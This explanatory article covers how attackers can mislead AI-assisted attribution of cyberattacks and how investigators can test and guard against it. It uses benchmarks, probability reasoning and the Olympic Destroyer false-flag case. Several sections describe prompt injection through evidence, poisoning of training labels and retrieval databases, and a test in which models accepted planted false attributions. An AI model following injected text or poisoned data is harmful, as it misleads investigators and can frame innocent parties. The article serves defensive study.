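# How attackers can mislead AI-assisted attribution of cyberattacks, and how investigators can guard against it

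## What AI-assisted attribution is and what it assumes

Attributing a cyberattack means establishing which machine, operator, group or sponsor was responsible. Investigators compare what an intruder left behind with what they know of earlier intrusions, and also consider other evidence, such as intelligence from human sources and the political situation. Security companies, national response teams, police forces and intelligence services do this work. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) dates the rise of automated methods to about 2015. The early ones were mostly classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples of past attacks. Large language models now do much of the reading and writing. An attacker who knows which clues this software relies on can plant false ones.

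### Four levels of responsibility

The question of who carried out a cyberattack can have several correct answers at once. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and illustrates them with an invented case. A computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84, attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken control of Karen's machine. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but neither man mentioned hacking.

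The nearest machine is Karen's and the operator is George. The ultimately responsible party might be George himself, Sergey, Ivan or the Russian state, and Lin treats that choice as largely legal and political. Evidence for one level does not establish the next. An internet address registered to George does not prove that he was the operator, and an investigator who stopped at his Chinese passport would wrongly accuse China.

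Working analysts add a level between operator and sponsor, called the group. A group often begins as a hypothesis that the same people are behind several intrusions. DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, describes a range from clusters of similar behaviour to a named person or organisation. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* has analysts build a cluster first, give it a temporary name, and only later promote it to a named group. Because each company defines its own clusters, the same attackers end up with many names. Cisco's "Static Tundra" is "Berserk Bear" to CrowdStrike, "Ghost Blizzard" to Microsoft and "Dragonfly" to Symantec.

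### Who makes the accusation, and what follows

On 29 December 2025 attackers struck renewable energy farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that, according to The Hacker News (2026), serves almost half a million customers. At the plant and the manufacturer they used wipers, malware that destroys data. Two competent investigations of this attack reached different conclusions.

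Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, started from the infrastructure. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the team examined the hijacked servers and routers the attackers had used, found related devices through commercial network data, and compared the pattern with descriptions that Cisco and the FBI had published. The pattern largely matched Static Tundra, which analysts link to the FSB's Center 16. ESET, a security company whose software blocked the wiper at one energy company, started from the malware and the way the attackers spread it. It attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group usually linked to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, reached the same view.

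Much of the disagreement arose because ESET and CERT Polska had different evidence. ESET could not see how the attackers first got in, and allowed that another group might have done the preparatory work for Sandworm. CERT Polska noticed the same similarities to Sandworm's tools but found them too general to identify the attacker. It attributed the attack to Static Tundra, although nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by that group before. Software that compared this attack with each group's past behaviour would probably have pointed to Sandworm, for much the same reasons as ESET.

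Governments then make their own judgement. In July 2026 the European Union held the FSB's 16th Centre responsible for a series of operations, including sabotage of Polish heat and power plants, in a statement published by its diplomatic service (EEAS, *Cyber / Russia*). CyberScoop (2026) reported that Britain joined the action. The EU named the same sponsor as CERT Polska, but its statement gives no technical evidence, so outsiders cannot use it to check either analysis.

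The accusation came with sanctions on nine people and four entities, the EU's largest such package to date, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). Such sanctions freeze the assets of those listed, forbid EU citizens and companies to fund them, and bar listed individuals from travel, as Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* explains. The United States often adds criminal charges. In August 2026 the FBI announced an indictment of 17 Iranian cyber actors, and the US Treasury (2026) imposed sanctions on four of them.

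Accusers also get things wrong in public. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had claimed victims across the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and other bodies. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, reported that the department changed "victims" to "targets" two days later because its own sworn affidavit had never alleged that much. The mistake concerned who had been breached, not who was responsible, but it shows that a public claim can go beyond the evidence behind it. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution "is what states make of it" and object to treating it as a technical puzzle that is either solved or not. On that view, how much certainty is enough depends on what the accuser plans to do next.

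### The process and the assumption behind each step

An AI-assisted investigation has five steps: collecting traces, extracting a description of the attack from them, looking up known groups, matching the description to those groups, and drafting a judgement.

Ordinary software does most of the collection, gathering network traffic, system logs, malware samples and feeds of known indicators. An indicator is a trace such as a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), an internet address or a string of text inside a program. Tracing a machine also takes legal work. In Lin's example, investigators find the Arkansas address on the victim's computer, subpoena the internet provider for the subscriber's name, and search Karen's computer under a warrant. They may find malware there that regularly contacts an address in Greece. If the provider has already deleted its records, the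 investigators can't trace the attack any further.

Investigators who reason from such traces assume that the intruder left them because the attack required it or through carelessness, not to influence an investigation. False flags, which are pieces of evidence planted to shift blame to another party, violate this assumption. Sandworm planted false flags in Olympic Destroyer, the malware it launched against the 2018 Winter Olympics.

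Some traces are easier to plant than others. Rani and colleagues grade each type by its resistance to manipulation. Indicators, control servers, common tools and public claims of responsibility get the lowest grade, while malware code, the choice of victims and the attacker's way of working get the highest. The grades are expert judgements on a three-point scale and are not based on experiments. Indicators also rank high for how directly they point to a culprit, which, combined with their low resistance to manipulation, makes them especially useful to a forger.

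Extraction turns this raw material into a form that allows comparison. Language models do much of this extraction because a large part of what the industry knows about attackers is in reports written in ordinary prose. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks: picking out the names of attackers, malware and victims, working out how they relate, building a timeline, and translating events into standard terms for tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). TTPs are the way an attacker works, as opposed to the traces left behind.

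Those terms usually come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue first released in 2015. Its tactics are the stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance or moving from one computer to the next. Each tactic includes several techniques, and many techniques have sub-techniques, such as sending a malicious attachment to a chosen person. The catalogue also profiles known groups, listing the techniques and software that published reports attribute to each. The April 2024 version contained 152 groups and a total of 839 techniques and sub-techniques.

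A language model that extracts facts from a report or a log has to treat everything in it as data. But the model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing text in the evidence that the model follows as an instruction. The same weakness exists at every later step where a language model processes text.

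The system then looks for known groups that fit the description. A language model can search a database and add the passages it finds to the question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes agents that do this in a loop, in which the model examines a result, chooses the next search or tool, runs it and reassesses. This step assumes that the sources are honest and independent of one another. Fabricated or doctored threat intelligence violates the first assumption. The second can fail without any malice, for example when five articles repeat one company's report and the system counts them as five confirmations.

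Honest sources also contradict each other. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that read several feeds about the same incident and linked it to two different groups. Contradictory knowledge was the most common of three broad kinds of failure in the general-purpose models from 2025 that they tested. An attacker who adds another conflicting report therefore exploits an existing weakness.

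Trained classifiers are used mainly for matching. For malware, the training examples are files from earlier attacks, each labelled with the group responsible; one public collection in the survey by Rani and colleagues holds 3,594 samples from 12 state-sponsored groups. The classifier returns the group whose examples a new file most resembles. Other classifiers work from lists of techniques. Language models can also do the matching. *AURA* (2025), a system of several cooperating models, names a likely group and nation. Its developers also scored its two best guesses together, because different groups often behave alike.

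Any such match assumes that attackers' habits are stable and distinctive. There is some evidence that they are stable. ESET found that Sandworm abandoned a script it had long used to spread wipers, but kept spreading them through the same Windows feature, which pushes settings to every computer in an organisation. The evidence that habits are distinctive looks weaker. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) counted how many groups have at least one behaviour that no other group shares. Only 52 of ATT&CK's 152 groups, or 34%, have a technique of their own. More of them, 73%, have software of their own, but only 24% do in Malpedia, a database that covers 800 groups. When the researchers pooled both sources and added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the underlying reports, 64% of groups still had no unique behaviour.

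Their test is strict, since a combination of common techniques may identify a group even when no single technique does. But a behaviour can also look unique only because nobody has yet reported it elsewhere. Attackers can exploit this assumption by imitating another group, and they can learn what to copy from the public profiles.

A classifier also depends on its labels, which come from earlier attributions. The 3,594-sample collection takes its group names from security companies' reports. If a false flag fooled the company that wrote a report, the planted traits become part of the framed group's profile, and later systems learn them as genuine. An attacker can try to cause this directly by poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from or looks up.

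Attribution labels can change even when nobody tampers with them. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces how Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike changed their attributions of a January 2022 attack on Ukrainian government bodies. Adamov and Carlsson first used published reports to attribute the attack to Ember Bear, a GRU unit, then ran trained classifiers and ChatGPT on the same evidence. The indicators overlapped with those of Sandworm, another GRU unit. The case for Ember Bear became strong especially after they fine-tuned the language model or gave it additional intelligence. They conclude that properly tuned AI can solve the attribution problem, but a single case with the answer fixed in advance is weak support for that. The improvement from additional intelligence also means that the result depends on who supplies that intelligence.

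In the last step, a language model drafts a judgement, with its reasons, for an analyst to accept, amend or reject. The draft inherits every assumption from the earlier steps, and fluent prose can make it hard to see which ones the judgement depends on most. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet made their behaviour auditable. An analyst who receives only the finished text cannot tell whether a conclusion is based on six independent clues or on one planted string repeated in six documents.

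### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker may simply want to avoid being identified. Framing someone else is harder, because investigators must settle on one particular party and the false conclusion must survive checking. A third aim is to blur the evidence so that several suspects remain plausible and no government feels sure enough to act. Noise injection, the addition of irrelevant or misleading data, suits this aim well. An attacker may also try to discredit the accuser, for instance by letting a false accusation become public and then exposing it. Blurring probably takes the least effort, because evidence can already be ambiguous. In Poland, it divided experts between two Russian services, with no sign that anyone had planted any of it.

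A defence against one kind of deception may do nothing against another. For example, if a system refuses to name anyone when the evidence conflicts, attackers will find it hard to frame someone else, but they can easily prevent any attribution by planting conflicting evidence.

An attacker already knows a good deal at the start. ATT&CK is public, and so are many of the reports in which companies explain which mistake gave a group away. CERT Polska uploaded its malware samples to analysis platforms so that others could check the work, so an imitator can study them too. A better-informed attacker knows which model the investigators use and can practise against a copy, and the best-informed has seen their private data. Investigators also have private knowledge. Lin describes decoy computers that record an intruder's behaviour, and monitoring equipment placed in advance on networks an adversary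 might use. Such equipment reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. An attacker cannot forge a consistent story for sensors he does not know about, and Lin argues that for reasons like this no adversary can be fully confident of staying hidden.

Besides knowledge, attackers need access, and how much they need depends on the method. Every attacker controls his own traces, which is enough for false flags, mimicry, noise and many prompt injections. Publishing a bogus report or uploading a mislabelled file requires little more. Changing an entry in ATT&CK is harder because only selected organisations can contribute to the catalogue, and changing an investigator's private database requires an intrusion or an insider. Attackers also differ in resources. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that states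 have large teams and deniable networks, and that criminal groups sometimes consist of state hackers working on the side. In that case, the same habits may appear under two sponsors without any imitation.

Attackers can plant false evidence for a model to analyse, or they can poison the model's data beforehand. Planted evidence misleads a sound model in a single investigation, and a sceptical analyst may still find the false clue in the case file. Poisoning corrupts the data used to identify a group, so the model can misattribute even genuine evidence. Re-examining that evidence will not reveal the fault, which affects every later case involving the same group. If the false data is in a database that the model searches, investigators can delete it, but a classifier trained on false labels needs retraining.

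### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of how much a clue should change an investigator's judgment is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the suspect carried out the attack than if someone else did.

likelihood ratio = P(clue, if the suspect did it) ÷ P(clue, if someone else did it)

A clue with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for or against the suspect, however well it fits. The most widely shared technique in ATT&CK, getting a user to open a malicious file, appears in the profiles of 79 of the 152 groups. Suppose the suspect is one of those 79, all the other groups are equally plausible, and every group uses each technique in its profile every time. The clue is certain to appear if the suspect carried out the attack and has a 78 in 151 chance of appearing if another group did, so the ratio is about 1.9.

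To apply the ratio, the investigator multiplies it by the odds that held before the clue came in:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented case, an investigator gives a group a 10% chance of being responsible before looking at the malware, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The malware contains an unusual string that occurs in half of that group's programs and in 1% of everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. The posterior odds are therefore 50 to 9, and the probability that the group is responsible rises from 10% to about 85%.

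The 1% figure applies only to attackers who wouldn't plant the string on purpose. If one in ten of the other possible culprits would plant it, the chance of finding the string when someone else is responsible rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. The ratio then drops from 50 to 4.6 and the probability from 85% to about 34%, even though the string, the malware and the group's history haven't changed.

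## Measuring the system's errors with and without deception

When an AI system names a group as the attacker, the weight of that answer as evidence depends on how often the system names the group when someone else was responsible. The system will make some of these errors even without deception. If it correctly attributes 60 of 100 attacks after someone has planted false evidence in them, the deception may have caused 30 of the 40 errors or none of them. To find out, a tester has to run the same cases without the false evidence.

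Most tests report precision, the share of a system's findings that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. Some also measure calibration, how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system, testers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps.

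### Extracting facts from reports and raw evidence

Early tests of language models on threat intelligence often used single sentences or short paragraphs. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 full reports, averaging about 3,000 words each, on campaigns by 86 groups. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract the responsible group, the start of the campaign, the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited and how they got in. Most of the reports name the group, so the test measured how well the models read reports rather than how well they attribute attacks.

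Precision and recall for the group's name were both between 0.87 and 0.89, but fell to between 0.72 and 0.77 when the start date also had to be right. The models found about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities, but roughly three in ten of those they listed were wrong. Reports often mention other groups and earlier attacks, and the models confused these with the incident being described. The usual remedies did little to improve the scores for group names. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered two of the models' scores from 0.89 to 0.82, and further training on similar reports lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.87 to 0.68.

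Mezzi and colleagues also ran every task ten times on settings meant to make the output repeatable. The range of likely scores was at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 when the models answered questions about a group from memory. They call this inconsistent, although 0.02 is small. The calibration error is more worrying. They could measure it only for GPT-4o, where it was 0.16 for group names and 0.28 for vulnerabilities. An analyst who used the model's confidence to decide which answers to check would often check the wrong ones.

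*The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger project, had better results. It used OpenAI's o3 to process 13,308 files from two decades of reporting. Two experts checked a sample of 100 and found a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.93. When the researchers ran ten reports ten times each, the score for the group's name never changed. But the precision and recall are averages that include easy items such as a report's title and date, and the researchers reviewed every group name by hand to merge spelling variants and aliases. o3 can extract facts well with that much human help, but an investigator in a hurry may not have it.

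In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested two cheap new models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the more capable GPT-6.1-Sol on the collection that Mezzi and colleagues had used. On 93 test reports, the two cheap models found at least 95% of the responsible groups, but their precision was about 0.3. Qian counted every additional name as an error and the earlier team did not, so the low precision does not show that models have got worse since 2025. GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well on group names as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

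Qian then examined the errors. Only 1.2% were invented names, while about two thirds were real names that the report mentioned as background. Two other language models did most of this labelling, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an attacker may only need to get another group's name into the text, without making the model hallucinate.

Investigators start with messier material than published reports. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, ran malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated computer that logs everything a program does. They gave the logs to three models and asked them to identify the malicious indicators, such as files and network addresses. For comparison, they applied two fixed rules, one that reported everything in the log and one that reported only what the malware had created or modified. The 45 logs in the final test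 contained 1,472 genuine indicators.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: report everything | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Rule: report what the malware created or modified | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The models raised far fewer false alarms than the rules but missed about seven in ten indicators. They reported values that looked malicious and overlooked ones that looked ordinary, such as files in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had altered. Vasan and colleagues did not test deception, but this tendency would help a forger, because planted clues are meant to stand out.

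The same models were better at recognising ATT&CK techniques in the logs. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.71 or 0.72, against 0.16 for a public library of detection rules. But all three missed masquerading, in which malware is disguised as something legitimate, although the labels recorded it in 21 of the logs. They also added unsupported links when they converted finished findings about an intrusion into a standard sharing format. GLM 5.2 produced 73 links between software, techniques and files, of which 38 were correct. Loading such a file into a database of group profiles adds the false links to the profiles.

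Older models were much worse at identifying techniques from articles. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, which follows the daily work of Microsoft's analysts, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models. No model had a precision above 0.35 or a recall above 0.23. The sandbox test used newer models but also different source material, so comparing the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

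### Naming the responsible group

Chen and colleagues also had the models write two short accounts of each incident, one of how it happened and one of who was behind it. A language model, checked against human experts, scored the accounts out of five. For accuracy, o3-mini averaged 4.6 on the cause and 3.7 on the attacker, and GPT-4o averaged 3.5 and 1.5.

Two benchmarks directly test whether a model can name the group behind an attack. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) came first, and largely the same team followed it with *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025). For *AthenaBench*, they collected public reports on real attacks and had GPT-5 rewrite each one as a list of behaviours without the group's name. Human reviewers then removed any remaining giveaways. The model under test has to name the group from the list in each of 100 cases.

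The newest scores come from Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, who ran ten models on both.

| Model | CTIBench, exact group | CTIBench, related groups also count | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |

Both models' scores fall by about half or more between two tests of the same skill. The tests also rank the ten models differently, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Berriche and colleagues say the disagreement comes largely from scoring, including how each test treats a group's aliases. Scoring probably doesn't explain all of it, because Sonnet's 86% already excludes credit for related groups. CTIBench has also been public for longer, so the models may have seen more of its cases in training.

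OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, and the best systems today would probably score higher. But changing the model may matter less than changing what it can look up. *CortexCTI* (2026) compared agents that searched plain files with agents that used an organised knowledge base, across a range of threat-analysis tasks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.743 overall with the knowledge base, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.609 with plain files. The error rate therefore depends on the whole system, including its database, and an investigator can't infer it from a model's published score.

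Good scores on prepared questions are also a poor guide to how well a model handles unsorted evidence. The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) had five models hunt for signs of an attack without a set question to answer. None passed. The best model reached the required standard on 5 of 13 ATT&CK tactics, and the other four did not reach it on any.

### Why a high score can mislead

Reported accuracy is often higher for specialised systems. *CyLens* (2025) describes a small model trained for threat intelligence that named the correct attacker 84% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. These scores measure performance on the groups and reports in the test, which may differ from those in a real investigation.

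In real cases, the culprit may be a group the classifier wasn't trained on. Unless its designers let it decline to answer, a classifier trained on 12 groups assigns every file to one of them, so it is wrong about every file from any other group. Many more than 12 groups exist. Suarez-Roman and colleagues still had 2,722 names for attackers after merging the aliases they could confirm. Suppose a system that can't decline is right in 90% of cases involving groups it knows, but a quarter of its real cases involve groups it doesn't know. Its accuracy in use is then at most 67.5%, and it attributes the attack to an innocent group in every case involving an unknown one.

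Reports from one security company can also end up in both the training data and the test. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found that companies' reports had strong regional and industry biases and overlapped little, even when they covered the same group. *A different cup of TI?*, an earlier comparison of two leading commercial services, found that on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators overlapped for the 22 groups both claimed to track. If one company wrote most of the reports on a group, a classifier can score well by recognising that company's customers, vocabulary or report template. Testers can check for this by keeping all of a company's reports out of training and testing on them. They should also train on older attacks and test on newer ones, because investigators have to attribute new attacks using what is known about past ones.

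A language model may have memorised the answer to a test case. One AthenaBench case omits the name APT41 but keeps the names of three malware families and several web addresses from the original report. A model trained on that report can identify the group from any of these without analysing the attackers' behaviour. The model o3 once supplied a report title that was missing from the file, apparently by inferring it from the web address.

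The hardest problem is that a test's answer key, like a classifier's training labels, consists of earlier attributions. AthenaBench takes its answers from what companies and security blogs published, so a score of 47% means that the model's answers matched theirs 47% of the time. If a false flag fooled the company, the test rewards a model for making the same mistake and penalizes it for detecting the deception. Honest disagreement between investigators also affects scores, since a benchmark that used ESET's attribution of the attack in Poland would mark CERT Polska's answer wrong. Adding more cases from the same sources doesn't solve this problem of circular labelling.

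Testers can measure errors more accurately by using cases where independent evidence, such as a confession or seized computers, supports the attribution. They can also stage attacks in a cyber range, a closed practice network where they know who did what. However, cases with independent evidence overrepresent attackers who got caught, and staged attacks may be tidier than real ones.

### A test with matched cases

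To measure the effect of deception, the tester runs each case in its original form and again in altered forms, so that any difference in the results comes from the alteration. The test should include some attacks by groups that the system doesn't know. Before the first run, the tester fixes the model version, the prompts, the database, the list of aliases and the scoring rules, and chooses which group each deception will try to frame.

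The tester first runs the clean case several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance. In the planted version, the tester adds a false clue, such as a string in the malware, and changes nothing else. In the imitated version, the tester replaces some of the attacker's techniques with those of the framed group, in a way that would still let the attack succeed. In the poisoned version, the tester leaves the case unchanged but corrupts the training data or the database, then restores a clean copy before doing anything else. A version with a harmless addition about as long as the false clue is a useful control, because any change to the input can alter a model's answer.

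In a small test, Qian planted one false sentence in each of 45 reports, crediting the attack to another organisation. DeepSeek's model accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM's in 96%, usually with high confidence. In another version, Qian added a mention of a made-up vulnerability, explicitly labelled as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek's model still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 27% of cases, and GLM's in 4.5%. Qian did not run these tests on GPT-6.1-Sol, so they don't show how well a stronger model would resist being misled.

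The results should include four measures. Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the system names the right group. Targeted misattribution is the share in which it names the group that the attacker chose to frame. Abstention is the share in which it names nobody, which is the right response to an unknown group but a success for an attacker who only wanted to avoid blame. The simplest check of calibration is to subtract the share of correct answers from the average confidence, counting only the cases in which the system named a group. Meng and colleagues also test whether a model can tell that a clue is deliberately misleading. This is useful, but a model could call a clue misleading and still accuse the framed group.

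The numbers in the following example are invented. A tester has 100 attacks by known groups. None of them is by group B, which the deceptions try to frame.

| Version (invented) | Right group | Group B | Another wrong group | No answer | Average confidence | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 84% | 82% |
| Planted | 45 | 27 | 10 | 18 | 83% | 55% |
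| Imitated | 52 | 14 | 12 | 22 | 76% | 67% |
| Poisoned | 60 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 86% | 68% |

With planted clues, the system failed to name the right group in 55 cases, but it had already failed in 30 of them without any deception. The planted clues reduced correct answers by 25 and increased accusations against B by 23. The system's confidence hardly changed, so the gap between its confidence and its success rate grew from 2 points to 28, and an analyst would get no warning. Imitation did less damage and lowered the system's confidence. Poisoning reduced correct answers by only 10 but added 14 accusations against B.

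The tester should also follow individual cases, because the totals don't show how many switched to B and how many switched away. Suppose that, of the 27 planted cases in which the system blamed B, it had blamed B in 3 during the clean run, been right in 20, and given another wrong answer or none in 4. The deception then switched 24 cases to B, slightly more than the difference between the totals.

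Investigators can also use these rates to work out how much weight to give the system's answer. Suppose it names B in 70% of the attacks that B carried out. In the clean run it named B in 4% of attacks by others, so the likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 4, or 17.5. If every other attacker planted evidence against B, the system would name B in 27% of attacks by others, and the ratio would be 70 ÷ 27, or about 2.6. If only one in ten did, the system would name B in 6.3% of attacks by others, and the ratio would be about 11.

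## Judging whether an indicator was planted

When an AI system attributes an attack to a group, its answer may depend on a few traces in a file or on a server. A close match with the suspect is weak evidence that a trace is genuine, because forgers choose traces that match. Investigators also need to know how much work it would take someone else to plant the trace, and whether it agrees with the rest of the evidence.

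### What each kind of clue costs to forge

Programs and documents pick up information from the computers they are made on. A post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) explains that file paths, timestamps and settings can reveal an attacker's native language, user name or organisation, provided the attacker overlooked this data and did not plant it. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2016) had already reported that attackers were planting timestamps, language strings and malware, and working under the names of groups that did not exist.

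The table ranks six kinds of clue from easiest to hardest to forge. The order is a judgement based on documented cases.

| Clue | What a forger needs | What keeping it consistent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed persona | A name and a public message | Behaving as such a group would for as long as anyone watches |
| Language strings | A dictionary or translation tool | Natural usage throughout the malware |
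| Timestamps | A tool that overwrites one field | Agreement with every other date in the case |
| Compiler metadata | A file to copy from, and knowledge that the field exists | Building the program with the tools that the metadata lists |
| Reused code | A published sample, or a theft if the code is private | Using the code as its owners do |
| Infrastructure | A rented server, or a break-in if the server must belong to another group | Hiding every connection from the forger's own machines |

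In their survey, Rani and colleagues give control servers the lowest grade for resistance to manipulation and malware code the highest. Both grades look too broad, because some servers and some code are much harder to use as false evidence than others. Anyone can rent a server abroad, but an attacker who wants to operate from a particular group's server must first break into it. Similarly, an attacker can easily copy a routine that a security company has published in a report, but will find it hard to obtain a tool that its owners have kept private.

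An attacker can now use a language model to forge strings in idiomatic Russian or Korean, so fluent text in malware is weaker evidence of the author's nationality than it was ten years ago.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, around the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through the organisers' networks. Display screens and Wi-Fi failed, and visitors could not print their tickets because the website was down. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* describes a worm that stole passwords, used them to copy itself to other computers, and wiped files on shared drives for an hour before disabling the machine. The worm also stopped the gates and lifts at one ski resort hotel.

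Within days, security companies had found links to several suspects. Cisco's research group, Talos, noticed that the worm cleared logs and deleted backups much as NotPetya had done in 2017. Intezer, which compares malware code, found overlaps with two Chinese groups, APT3 and APT10. Microsoft announced that the worm used a leaked exploit called EternalRomance, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

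Most of these clues were weak. The worm shared 18.5% of its code with an APT3 tool, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. The worm also loaded four data structures from a public demonstration of another leaked exploit but never used them. Talos thought the author had probably left them as a trap, though they could also be the remains of an abandoned feature. The link to APT10 was harder to dismiss, because Intezer had seen that function for generating encryption keys only in APT10's malware. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that so many unrelated overlaps in one program might themselves indicate a false flag.

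The clues that pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group, were more specific. The worm looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat when it robbed a Bangladeshi bank in 2016. The worm's wiper overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, a method Talos had otherwise seen only in a wiper from Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. But the security company BAE Systems had already published the file names and the wiping routine.

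Both groups' malware also unlocked a hidden component with a password supplied at launch. Lazarus used passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the malware, whereas the worm's password was "123" and was stored in the worm. Kaspersky considered this protection pointless in a program that has to spread on its own, and thought it unlikely to be Lazarus's work.

Kaspersky's similarity software then found what looked like proof of a link to Lazarus. The Rich header in the worm's wiper perfectly matched those in Lazarus components and matched no other file Kaspersky had ever seen, clean or malicious. The Rich header is a short list near the start of a Windows program, written by Microsoft's linker, the tool that joins the program's compiled parts into one file. It records which tools and versions contributed to the program and how many parts each supplied. Microsoft has published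 no documentation for it.

Because the attack did not fit Lazarus's motive and methods, some Kaspersky researchers compared the header with the rest of the file by hand, as the company explains in a separate technical post. According to the header, the wiper was built from three C++ source files with Visual Studio 6, Microsoft's development tools from 1998. That description matched the Bluenoroff sample exactly. But the Olympic wiper referred to a Windows library that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it had the kind of startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

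The analysts then built equivalent code with Visual Studio 2010 to see what a genuine header would contain. The new header listed 14 C++ components and 99 imported functions, while the wiper's header listed 3 and 77. The wiper's header, which the attackers had copied from a Lazarus file, also listed none of the 2010 tools and included Visual Studio 6 components that were missing from the program. A standard linker could not have produced either discrepancy.

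The attackers had also forgotten to fake the Rich header in one version of the wiper. Someone in France uploaded this version to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its header appeared genuine. It shut computers down at once instead of waiting an hour, so Kaspersky suspected that the attackers had made it in a hurry. According to its timestamp, it was built at 10:42 GMT. According to a later US Department of Justice indictment, the attackers launched the wiper in an IT supplier's network at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, which is also 10:42 GMT. The match suggests that the timestamp is real, unless prosecutors took the launch time from the file.

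Proving the forgery did not show who was behind it. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used the same hosting and privacy services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, and immediately wondered whether someone was framing Sofacy too. Talos concluded that the available technical evidence was not enough to clearly attribute the attack.

In October 2020, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed the attack on Unit 74455 of the GRU, the unit behind Sandworm, and said it had tried to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, put the probability at 95% or more. In the same week, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against six officers of the unit and linked the attack to the ban on Russian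 athletes competing under their national flag.

According to the indictment, the officers had analysed Lazarus's malware in the preceding months in order to imitate it. They had also used some of the attack's infrastructure to set up email accounts in the name of the head of the company that supplied the Games' timekeeping devices. The department itself points out that these remain accusations. Anyone with the two files can repeat Kaspersky's check of the header, but the case against Sandworm depends more on evidence that governments hold.

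### Borrowed tools and invented culprits

A year before the Olympic attack, Lazarus had tried to pass for Russian. Security Affairs reported that its malware for attacking banks used Russian words in Latin letters as commands and status messages. The spelling exposed the attempt because some words followed the pronunciation guide of an online translation service instead of the usual way of writing Russian in Latin script, as SecurityWeek explained. BAE Systems also found mistranslations that changed the meaning entirely. One command that CyberScoop quoted, "podgotovkaskotiny", means roughly "preparing the livestock".

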